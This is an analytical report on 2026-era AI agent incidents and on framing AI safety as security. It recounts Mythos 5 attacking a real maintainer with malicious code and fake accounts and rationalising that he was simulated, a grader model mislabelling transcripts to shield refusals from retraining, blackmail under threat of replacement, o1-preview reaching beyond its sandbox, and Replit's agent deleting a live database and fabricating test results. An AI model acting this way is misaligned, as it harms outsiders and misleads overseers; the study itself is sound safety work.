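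*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three of the company's own incidents from that summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after an error in a third-party test environment connected them to the internet. Anthropic adds that Claude's instructions had described a simulation without internet access. The incidents began as containment failures because the barrier was missing, although the models hadn't broken it.

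AISI gave the agents internet access deliberately, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. Not every control held, because the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions and broke the site's terms of service. But most of its steps, such as opening an account and proposing a change, were normal uses of GitHub that are open to anyone. The same was true of the Russian Pages on Facebook.

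Limits on authority are harder to write down than limits on access. AISI had not told the agents to leave strangers alone, and says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The agents did have a list of excluded targets, and when AISI later questioned Mythos 5, the model occasionally pointed out that the maintainer was not on it. No list could name everyone the agents should leave alone. Human security testers also work under a written scope, but their employers can count on them to know that an unlisted stranger is off limits.

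### Telling the model that its target was real

The agent had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the test. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

The investigators summarized the session until just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, in the form an agent uses when its context is full. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added as many as 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Starting from each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with software generating the replies so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they gave the model each version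 and asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting those where it only prepared the next step. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

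The three attacks are alarming, but the explicit prohibition did reduce the number from 25, whereas sixteen facts about the target had no visible effect. With 25 trials, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be from about 4% to 30%. A prohibition might also work better in the operator's own instructions, where companies would normally put it, than in the model's notes.

Six of the seven models compared, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

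Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 cited the project's CLAUDE.md file in 90% of its answers. This file holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and many real programmers have one. In 34% of answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake environment, although the year was 2026.

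All the bad arguments were for carrying on. If the model had simply been confused, it should sometimes have argued badly for stopping too. The investigators call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

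### Newer models

The investigators gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether the July run was an anomaly. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it refrained.

| Model | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
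| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters most for GPT-5.5. Its zero looks as good as Opus 5.5's, but a model that holds back because it can't get an email account may not hold back when it can. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, since the model ran out of context before finishing 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

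The newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their data can't separate the two explanations. Both could be true, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests that test awareness hides at least some misbehaviour.

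### What carries over from human insiders

Most of the insider-threat measures that work on agents don't depend on the employee's character. For example, a model that can't read an executive's email can't learn about his affair from it. Benjamin Wright, a researcher on the blackmail study, told VentureBeat that the most important step for companies was to be careful about broad permissions and to keep people overseeing the agents. Many employers also disable a worker's login before they meet with him to dismiss him. If the fictional company had done this with its agent, the agent could not have sent Kyle Johnson anything.

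Logging also works for agents, and it can record more about them than about human insiders. AISI's alert came from general traffic monitoring that wasn't designed for misbehaving models. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. An employer investigating a spy has no comparable record of the spy's past actions.

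Companies also limit what an employee may do alone, for instance by requiring a second signature on large payments. This works for agents when a careful human provides the second signature. The open-source maintainer was in effect such a second signer, and he stopped the attack.

### Motive, warning signs and punishment

Motive is much less useful for explaining what an agent does. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, a founder closing his company has quietly paid himself $35,000 and asks an agent on his laptop to help with the paperwork. GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused to continue, and in some it warned the investors against the founder's wishes. If a person acted as an accomplice in one case and a whistleblower in another, investigators would look for what had changed his mind, but here the model and the scenario were the same in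 every run.

The fraud examiners' three signs fit this case somewhat better. Mythos 5 was under pressure from a very hard task, had an opportunity through the open internet, and used arguments about simulated people as a rationalisation. But AISI created the pressure and could remove it by fixing the task, whereas few employers can pay off an embezzler's debts in advance.

The usual warning signs of an insider threat, such as debt, are missing in an AI agent. The agent's written reasoning is a patchy replacement for them. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In one incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

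Interviews are also less reliable with AI agents than with humans. When investigators asked Mythos 5 about the attack, it often gave the right answer, but it attacked anyway when they let it continue. The investigators did have a major advantage over anyone investigating a human, because they could return the model to the same moment 25 times, change one fact and see what it did.

Nobody can send a model to prison. The nearest equivalent to firing a model is replacing it, and in the blackmail study the threat of replacement was one of the triggers for the harm. (Human employees can also become dangerous once they know they are leaving, which is why employers disable their logins before telling them.) Punishing one agent also doesn't deter the others unless the developer includes the case in their training.

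A developer can retrain a model and change every copy that runs on the new version, as training on the ethical-advice chats did for the blackmail scenario. Employers can't change their whole staff this way through training. But retraining can spread bad behavior just as widely, and a new version may behave worse than the one a company vetted. In an earlier sabotage test, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not seem to behave this way.

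### One employee, many copies

People who read access logs assume that each account belongs to one person. At AISI, one agent made several accounts and then left public instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and followed. OpenAI's agents had shared a login in much the same way. An operator can reduce this problem by issuing separate credentials for each run, but can't stop an agent from registering accounts under made-up identities on someone else's website.

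Shared tendencies are harder to deal with. Software that flags an agent for behaving differently from the others won't help if they are all copies that behave the same way. Requiring a second approval also loses much of its value. Suppose an agent makes a certain kind of bad decision in 5% of cases, and the agent that checks its work misses 5% of bad decisions. If their errors are independent, a bad decision gets through in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% of cases. If the same flaw in the same model causes both errors, the figure could be close to 5%, which is about what it would be without the second agent.

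Lynch and colleagues found a version of this in models that grade other models. They used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The grader only had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. Its error rate fell to 3.3% when it was told that "compliant" transcripts would be used that way instead. Given an explicit option to decline, it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases.

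Many people would sympathise with the grader's objection, but anyone who relied on its labels would have been misled. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of cases under the first prompt. A checker from another developer may therefore be more independent, but this test can't show by how much, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models were likely to care about.

Human colleagues aren't fully independent either, since they share bosses, incentives and gossip. But someone who tries to recruit a colleague into a fraud risks being reported, which is part of why a second signature is useful. If both signers are copies of the same model, the second may go along without being recruited.

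### Whether agents only inherit old access risks

A sceptical security manager could reply that agents bring no new risk. An agent can do only what its account allows, so if it opens the payroll file, the account's permissions were already too loose. On this view, fixing the permissions solves the problem.

This is nearly right for the payroll file, and it is the best place to start. The harm in the blackmail study also depended on access that few companies would knowingly give. Aengus Lynch, who worked on that study and its successor, told VentureBeat in 2025 that permission barriers largely prevented current systems from doing such things.

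The AISI incident is harder to explain this way. The agent that attacked the open-source project had only the access that anyone with an internet connection has, so the project had no excessive permissions to revoke. AISI could have restricted the agent's internet access, and now plans finer controls, but many useful agents need to write to strangers and post on public sites.

The sceptical view also leaves out how often people misuse the access they have. The payroll settings may have been loose for years without anyone opening the file, because employees knew the rule and followed it. Giving an agent the same access changes the likelihood of misuse. Nobody knows how likely it is in an ordinary office. The nine runs in 43 came from a model without its usual safeguards on a very hard task, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But tests of the particular model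 give at least some idea of the likelihood, which a permissions review can't.

Even if agents were no more likely than employees to misuse their access, their incidents would be more likely to happen together. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year. It can expect about one case a year, and perhaps four or five in a bad year. Now suppose it instead has 1,000 copies of one agent, which all misuse their access when a certain tool breaks, once in 1,000 years. The average is still one case a year, but all 1,000 cases would happen at once. Real agents fall somewhere in between, since 34 of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs passed without an unsanctioned action. But hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and insider-threat teams are used to looking for one person.

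## Whether making AI safe is like defending a computer

Insider-threat teams deal with staff nobody designed, while AI developers make their models through training and try to get them to pursue what developers and users intend. Researchers call this work alignment and have argued for years about whether it needs the habits of a security professional.

### Search without malice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that making AI safe is like defending a computer. He made the argument in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation between a security expert and a philanthropist. He took the phrase "security mindset" from Bruce Schneier, who uses it for the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail.

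The expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰, possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, finding one by testing a billion random inputs a second would take around 10²²⁹¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Someone who understands the program might still find one in an afternoon.

Yudkowsky thinks the attacker's malice matters less in this comparison than the attacker's search for weaknesses. Any process that selects strongly for particular results can reach states that random inputs never would. A very capable AI searching for the best way to reach its goal would be such a process, so its designers should expect it to find any gap between what they specified and what they meant.

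He distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", in which a programmer thinks of attacks and blocks them one by one. An ordinary paranoid hides the file of users' passwords, then encrypts it, then hides the key. A better designer has the computer store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse, and compare hashes when someone logs in. The designer then no longer has to assume that a thief can't read the file.

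Yudkowsky wants AI designers to remove assumptions in the same way. Someone once told him that an AI was unlikely to improve dramatically overnight while nobody was watching. He replied that the design shouldn't depend on that guess. The system could measure its own improvement and, if it passed a set limit, suspend itself until a programmer approved.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* gives a more formal example. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, chooses whatever plan brings it the most reward. Hutter imagined that people would control the reward signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal. If R(x) is the reward from plan x, then predicting that AIXI will follow plan p means claiming that R(x) ≤ R(p) for every plan x it could find. The prediction is wrong if any of those plans brings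 more reward than p, and AIXI by definition searches for such plans.

Arbital concedes that the two mindsets are "not identical", because an AI that turns out well is not an adversary. But it argues that building such an AI takes similar scrutiny.

In Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the expert adds that nobody can add robustness to a new kind of system afterwards. The philanthropist wants quick tips for a drone company whose boss isn't worried about security. The expert guesses that tips might reduce the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1. These numbers are part of the fiction, so they illustrate the claim but aren't evidence for it.

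### Pope's objection

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope doubts that intuitions from computer security are any guide to machine learning. He compares them to intuitions about bouncing balls, which mislead people about quantum mechanics. In the same reply, he puts the chance of AI ending in disaster at about 5%.

Pope's main argument is that training has no adversary. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But an alignment technique that produces a model with good values 99% of the time doesn't work less well after it's used. As he puts it, "There's no creative intelligence that's plotting your demise." He accepts that users attack finished models, but points out that ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself.

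Pope also denies that training creates something like AIXI. A language model predicts text, but it doesn't follow that it wants to predict text well. He compares this to water, which settles at the lowest point it can reach but doesn't dig a lakebed deeper to get lower.

He also thinks that people in machine learning have done better by trying things than by presuming failure. Theorists wrongly expected very large neural networks to memorise their training data and learn nothing general. Yudkowsky had assumed that the generative adversarial network, a method for generating images, couldn't have worked on the first try, but its inventor said it worked in less than a day. This example is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's intuitions, though one reader replied that other people may have tried similar ideas, failed and published nothing.

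The 99% argument depends on what the percentage measures. Pope is counting attempts to produce a good model. If 99 in 100 attempts succeed, a developer has a 1% chance of a bad model, which is serious but stable. Suppose instead that one model behaves well in 99% of its attempts at a task, and that training includes a task it can't do honestly. If it cheats in one attempt out of 100, the 99 honest attempts earn nothing and the cheating one earns full marks. Training then makes cheating more common, so the rate of good behavior falls below 99% even though nobody planned it.

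Pope's remedy is to avoid rewarding bad actions, which he acknowledges isn't easy. Before the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's training rewarded an agent for breaking into a store of answers, and the company says it can't catch every faulty task.

Pope adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. That is probably true of teaching values, but as the same reader pointed out, parents also childproof the house. Parents can keep bleach out of a toddler's reach without regarding the child as an enemy.

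### The concession in the replies

The reader argued that security differs from other software work because the system can respond to what its makers do, and that an intelligent AI can do this too. Pope answered that the laws governing training don't respond to anyone, but that a misaligned AI would, so a security mindset would be appropriate if developers had already created one. Pope's original post had said much the same about a sufficiently catastrophic failure.

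The reader agreed that training is neutral, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. In the reader's view, most combinations of scoring rule and training data lead to misaligned AI, so developers need a security mindset to choose the right one. Pope thought researchers had already made enormous progress on this problem. His example was a language model that, with more pretraining, relied less on shortcuts and more on general features of language.

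By this point their disagreement was narrower than whether AI safety resembles security. Yudkowsky's position holds only if strong optimisation, in training or in the finished model, will usually find harmful gaps in whatever the designers specify. Pope's holds only if ordinary training usually produces good values and developers recognise the exceptions before those models can do much damage.

The exceptions are hard to recognise, because developers have to test a model as if it were misaligned to find out whether it is. Pope's concession therefore justifies some adversarial testing of finished models even if he is right about training, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's pessimism about whether training can work.

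### Six analogies, two of them tested

Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, set out specific comparisons between computer security and the safety training of language models:

- Prompt injection resembles memory corruption, in which an attacker exploits a bug to change a program's memory, because both blur the line between data and instructions.
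- The search for jailbreaks resembles the search for unknown software flaws, because attacks cost much less than defences.
- Developers add safety training to a finished model, much as engineers added security to an internet designed without it.
- Reward hacking resembles dishonest internet routing.
- A model can behave differently in tests, as some malware does.
- Where failure would be catastrophic, developers need mathematical guarantees.

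For the last of these, Williams-King and colleagues compare NASA with ordinary software companies. Professional code has about 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, so a program of 400,000 lines would have 6,000 to 20,000. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of that size to reach 0.01 per 1,000, or about four bugs. But they admit that a proof about an AI would have to cover things like human intentions, which are difficult to formalise, and more money would not remove that obstacle.

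The routing comparison concerns the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. Traffic takes the shortest advertised route, and nobody checks whether the advertisements are true. A dishonest operator can advertise a short route to addresses it doesn't own, then divert or discard the traffic. Williams-King and colleagues liken this to reward hacking because a participant benefits by giving the system a false signal.

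The earlier security case assumes several parties with their own interests. Those parties aren't always malicious, since the paper's appendix notes that operators have diverted traffic by mistake. Reward hacking doesn't need a second party. A model that hacks its reward may be pursuing the score its designers chose, whereas a dishonest operator wants something the protocol's designers never offered.

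So cryptographic proof of who may advertise a route does little here, because developers already know which model submitted the answer. The more general advice to verify results separately does carry over, provided that the model can't fool the second check as well. The most useful record in a case of reward hacking is of what the task rewarded and whether anyone could have done it honestly, and a log of who advertised which route has nothing comparable.

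Malware analysts run suspicious programs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can pause and inspect. Some malware looks for signs that it is on a virtual machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and does nothing harmful if it finds them. The malware's author expected analysts and wrote that check, but an AI model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

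The malware comparison also implies that a model will behave better when it detects a test. Some models do, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test. But Mythos 5 justified attacking a real maintainer partly on the grounds that it was in a test and he was simulated.

More realistic tests and continued monitoring after release still help in both cases. But a tester who records only "harmless" or "harmful", as a malware analyst might, leaves out the model's stated beliefs about its situation. Without those, nobody can tell whether a good result came from good values, suspicion of a test or a practical obstacle.

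### Whether a model can be safe by itself

Both sides of the dispute so far discuss how to make a model safe. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. Their clearest example is phishing. A fraudulent email may only ask someone to open an attachment before a deadline. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to write any phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They recommend putting most defences elsewhere, such as in email scanners.

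This argument is persuasive about misuse, the essay's main subject, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that it applies "less strongly" to many other failures, including accidents and reward hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's later tests support that qualification. In the same simulated challenges, Mythos 5 often tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders and Opus 5.5 never did, so much of the difference must come from the models themselves. In the replays, investigators told Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real and it kept attacking, so its behavior there wasn't due to missing context.

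The researcher Matthew Barnett objects to analogies more generally. He thinks people often mistake AI risk analogies for arguments, and choose them for the picture they evoke. One of his examples compares developing AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison shouldn't be to a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee analogy shows that a carefully raised creature could turn dangerous, but not how likely an AI is to do so.

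Barnett would rather people argued directly about how AI systems work. A critic replied that nobody has a detailed theory of future systems, so Barnett's own "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends also rests on intuition. That is a reasonable complaint about forecasts, but researchers can now test many claims about existing models without relying on an analogy.

Barnett's warning applies to both sides. Pope objects to borrowing intuitions from security but then borrows some from parenting. Yudkowsky's comparison does better on Paul Bartha's test because Yudkowsky states how the cases are connected: strong search finds rare failures. People can check whether a given AI searches in that way, but facts about chimpanzees would not help them check anything about the AI.

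### Sorting by intent

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose separating the two fields by intent. AI safety would deal with unintended harm, including harm from misaligned goals, and AI security would deal with deliberate attacks, including prompt injection.

They illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If the text changes by accident, the number will almost certainly no longer match. This won't stop Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against Eve. The proposal has practical appeal because accidents and attacks often need different tools and specialists.

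Williams-King and colleagues recount an episode that is hard to classify. OpenAI was testing its o1-preview model on a hacking challenge that required it to retrieve a secret text from a target program, but the target failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a service outside its intended environment that controlled such programs, and used it to start the target.

Nobody was attacking OpenAI, so under the definitions of Lin and colleagues this is a safety problem. But the model did what an intruder would do, and restricting access to the service is a job for a security team. It also wasn't an accident like line noise, since the model took each step to reach the secret text. The definitions leave unclear whose intent counts, though the adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are all people and organisations, such as hackers, states and malicious insiders.

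Reward hacking causes a similar difficulty. It counts as a safety problem, as noise does, but an agent that edits the tests so that its faulty program passes is acting like Eve when she changed both the message and its checksum. When choosing defences, it is more useful to ask whether anything is searching for a way past them than whether anyone means harm.

Lin and colleagues recognise that the fields overlap and recommend teams with expertise in both. Those teams would still need a rule for who responds first. Under the US agencies' guidance of October 2026, the answer for AI agents depends on whether an operator or an adversary instructed the agent to act.

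### What recent models show

The incidents of 2026 support Yudkowsky's premise about search better than any evidence available in 2017. Agents in several tests reached systems their operators hadn't expected them to, often because the intended task was broken. Mythos 5's one-sided arguments for continuing its attack may be another result of selection, though the evidence that training caused them is indirect.

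These cases also weaken Pope's comparison with water. An agent that plans how to make its cheating look honest to a grader is taking creative steps towards a score. But it may not value the score for its own sake, and the behaviour of a few models on difficult hacking tasks doesn't show what training usually produces.

Other results support Pope's view. For example, Anthropic's training on ethical-advice chats also stopped blackmail in tests. Nothing in the training process worked against the developers, and behaviour improved in situations the training examples didn't cover, much as Pope would expect. The result also counts against the strongest version of the claim that nobody can add robustness later, since developers made this improvement to an existing kind of model without redesigning it.

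Such improvements are hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this suspicion, some blackmail appeared where there had been none, but most of the improvement remained. The result therefore doesn't fully support either side.

The results also don't show how either approach would work on an AI much more capable than the people checking it, which was Yudkowsky's main concern. He could accept every success so far and still expect the methods to fail on such an AI. Pope expects existing alignment methods to keep working with new capabilities, as he thinks they have in the past. Researchers can test this on each new generation of models, but only up to the most capable model built so far.

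## Ways to classify AI failures that do not start from an attacker

When an AI agent deletes a company's records, someone has to classify the incident and choose a fix, even if researchers never agree that AI safety resembles computer security. Two kinds of method let them do this without first looking for an attacker. One sorts failures by cause, and the other starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes.

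### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes Fast Company's interview with Replit's chief executive, the app, the agent and the database were all on Replit's platform, and the database held executives' contact details.

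The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* reports that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The agent also reportedly fabricated data and test results, and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the database to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with a machine-written summary, describes "permanent data loss".

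A team working from a catalogue of attacks, such as MITRE's, would ask how the intruder got in and whose password they used. Lemkin had let the agent in himself, so the team could record only the destruction at the end. It would probably issue new credentials and search whatever the agent had read for planted instructions. That search is worth doing, because an agent that follows planted text can leave the same empty tables. But if it finds nothing, the catalogue gives the team no reason to look at how Replit had set up its platform. (OWASP's and Cisco's newer lists do have a place for the case, under different names.)

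### Sorting by cause

Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the ways AI could cause harm into four areas:

- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
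- Structural risks: harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues chose their risk areas according to the remedies each calls for. For misuse, developers try to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. For misalignment, developers try to train a better model, and also restrict and monitor it like an untrusted insider in case the training fails. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues suggest more capable models, software that checks actions before they take effect, gradual release, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. They warn that this is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and don't cover everything.

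The paper then sets mistakes and structural risks aside. It is about harm severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering makes mistakes on that scale unlikely. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can't supply. These limits are sensible for that paper, but they leave a company that has lost a database to work out most of the details itself.

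Nobody accuses Lemkin of misuse, so the choice is mainly between misalignment and a mistake, and it depends on what the agent knew. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" so broadly that it covers a model acting on a bias it has learned as a kind of instinct, and one whose training has taught it that a harmful action is good. The agent had the instruction about the freeze, so ignoring it looks like misalignment. But if the agent thought the live database was a disposable copy, it made a mistake. Lemkin was also unsure why the agent made its false statement about recovery. According to Fortune, he thought it had either made the statement up or not known what the platform could do.

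Asking the agent doesn't settle whether it made a mistake or was misaligned. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a language model can give a plausible account of its reasons without having access to them. The distinction matters for the remedy because making a model more capable would reduce mistakes but might let a misaligned model do more damage.

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies risks by who caused them, whether they intended to, and when the risks arise. It avoids the word "knowingly". Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by collecting other people's lists of risks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, and the team could classify 1,480 of them this way.

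| Question | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Who caused it? | AI 42%, humans 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Was it intended? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear in the rest |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after 62%, both or unclear 25% |

Frameworks attribute risks to AI systems slightly more often than to people. This comparison is based on what people have written down, and it doesn't measure how often the risks occur or how severe they are. A second scheme in the repository sorts risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains, of which the average framework covers eight.

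The AI Incident Database displays machine-assigned MIT codes for the Replit case: AI, unintentional, post-deployment, and "lack of capability or robustness". Each is defensible, but someone who blames the people who let an agent under development reach live data would code the case as human and perhaps as pre-deployment. Intent is even harder to code, because the repository defines a risk as unintentional if it is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and nobody knows what outcome the agent expected when it sent the command. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI is a simplification, because many risks arise from the two together.

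Experts and language models can at least apply the codes with some consistency. In a pilot study reported in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight language models classified ten incidents. On the three causal questions, every model matched the experts' agreed answers better than the experts had matched each other. But they all read the same reports, so they could agree on a cause and still be wrong. The experts agreed poorly about the severity of harm, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

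Incident reports often limit how well failures can be classified. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes are not enough to explain incidents involving agents, and that reports should include structured information such as the user's prompts. News reports also cover some kinds of incident more than others. The MIT AI Risk Repository tags about half of reported incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. Deepfakes have to be seen to have an effect, whereas a company may prefer not to disclose that its agent deleted a folder. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, though Cyera sells products for controlling agents and has an interest in reporting a large number.

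### Starting from the harm

Ferry service in Washington state once stopped because a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device was triggered when the ferries moved with the cars on board, and tow trucks had to clear the cars before service could resume. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe this in the *STPA Handbook* as a case in which no component failed.

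Older methods of safety analysis look for parts that can break, estimate how often each one does, and combine the results. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating accidents as failures of control instead. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with a harm and works back to the control failures that could cause it.

1. **Losses.** The people with a stake in the system list what they are not willing to lose, such as lives or the aircraft.
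2. **Hazards.** Analysts identify states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as an aircraft leaving the runway. Turning a hazard round gives a constraint, which here is that the aircraft must stay on the runway.
3. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. The crew sets the brake controller, the controller operates the brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels.
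4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask whether it could cause a hazard if it is missing, if someone gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Brakes that come on during a normal take-off are one case.
5. **Causes.** Only now do they ask why. A sensor may be wrong, a pilot may misunderstand what the automation is doing, or someone may have left a condition out of the software's requirements.

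In STPA, Leveson and Thomas require analysts to define hazards "regardless of the cause". An intruder can appear at the last step as one of several reasons for an unsafe command. The earlier steps would be the same without an intruder, which is why people also use STPA for security.

### The deletion as a control problem

For Lemkin's project, the losses would include his business records. One hazard is that live records are missing and nobody can restore them in time. Another is that the user believes something false about the state of the data.

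A diagram of the project shows two weak points. Lemkin imposed the freeze by telling the agent about it, so the only thing enforcing the freeze was the agent it was supposed to restrain. Much of what he knew about tests and recovery also came from the agent. Three unsafe commands follow from these weak points.

| Command | When it is unsafe | Possible causes | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes records | During a freeze | It ignores the instruction, mistakes the live database for a copy, or follows planted text | The database refuses the agent's changes during a freeze |
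| The user restores a backup | Too late | The agent says that no backup will work | The platform shows the user which backups exist |
| The user accepts the agent's work | After failed tests | The agent invents the results | The platform runs the tests and reports them itself |

The causes in the first row are misalignment, a mistake and an attack. The same constraint deals with all three, so an engineer can adopt it before the investigation ends.

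Replit's fixes were similar. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to NDTV, he promised a postmortem. He also announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Replit thought of these measures within days, and separating the two databases is ordinary good practice. STPA still has an advantage, because someone could have done the analysis before the deletion. It also leads to the third row, which none of the three measures covers.

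Later deletions make a stronger case for starting from the harm, because their causes vary so much. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how an agent erased three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The founder blamed the coding tool Cursor and the Claude Opus model, among others, and many people online blamed the founder. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 erased a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files* concerns a technical error with Windows junctions, which make one folder stand in for another. Someone sorting by cause might put these cases in different categories and never count them together. A rule that no agent may destroy the only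 copy of anything would have limited the damage in each.

The method also applies to the invented travel figure in next year's budget, which no access rule could have prevented. The hazard is a budget with figures nobody can trace, and the constraint is that every figure must link to its source.

### What analysts have found at AI companies

Several researchers have tried STPA on the companies that build the most advanced models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found human and organisational causes of harm, such as commercial pressure to keep a system running, that less structured analysis can miss. The most detailed attempt, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), combined STPA with two related methods to study a coding agent inside a typical AI company.

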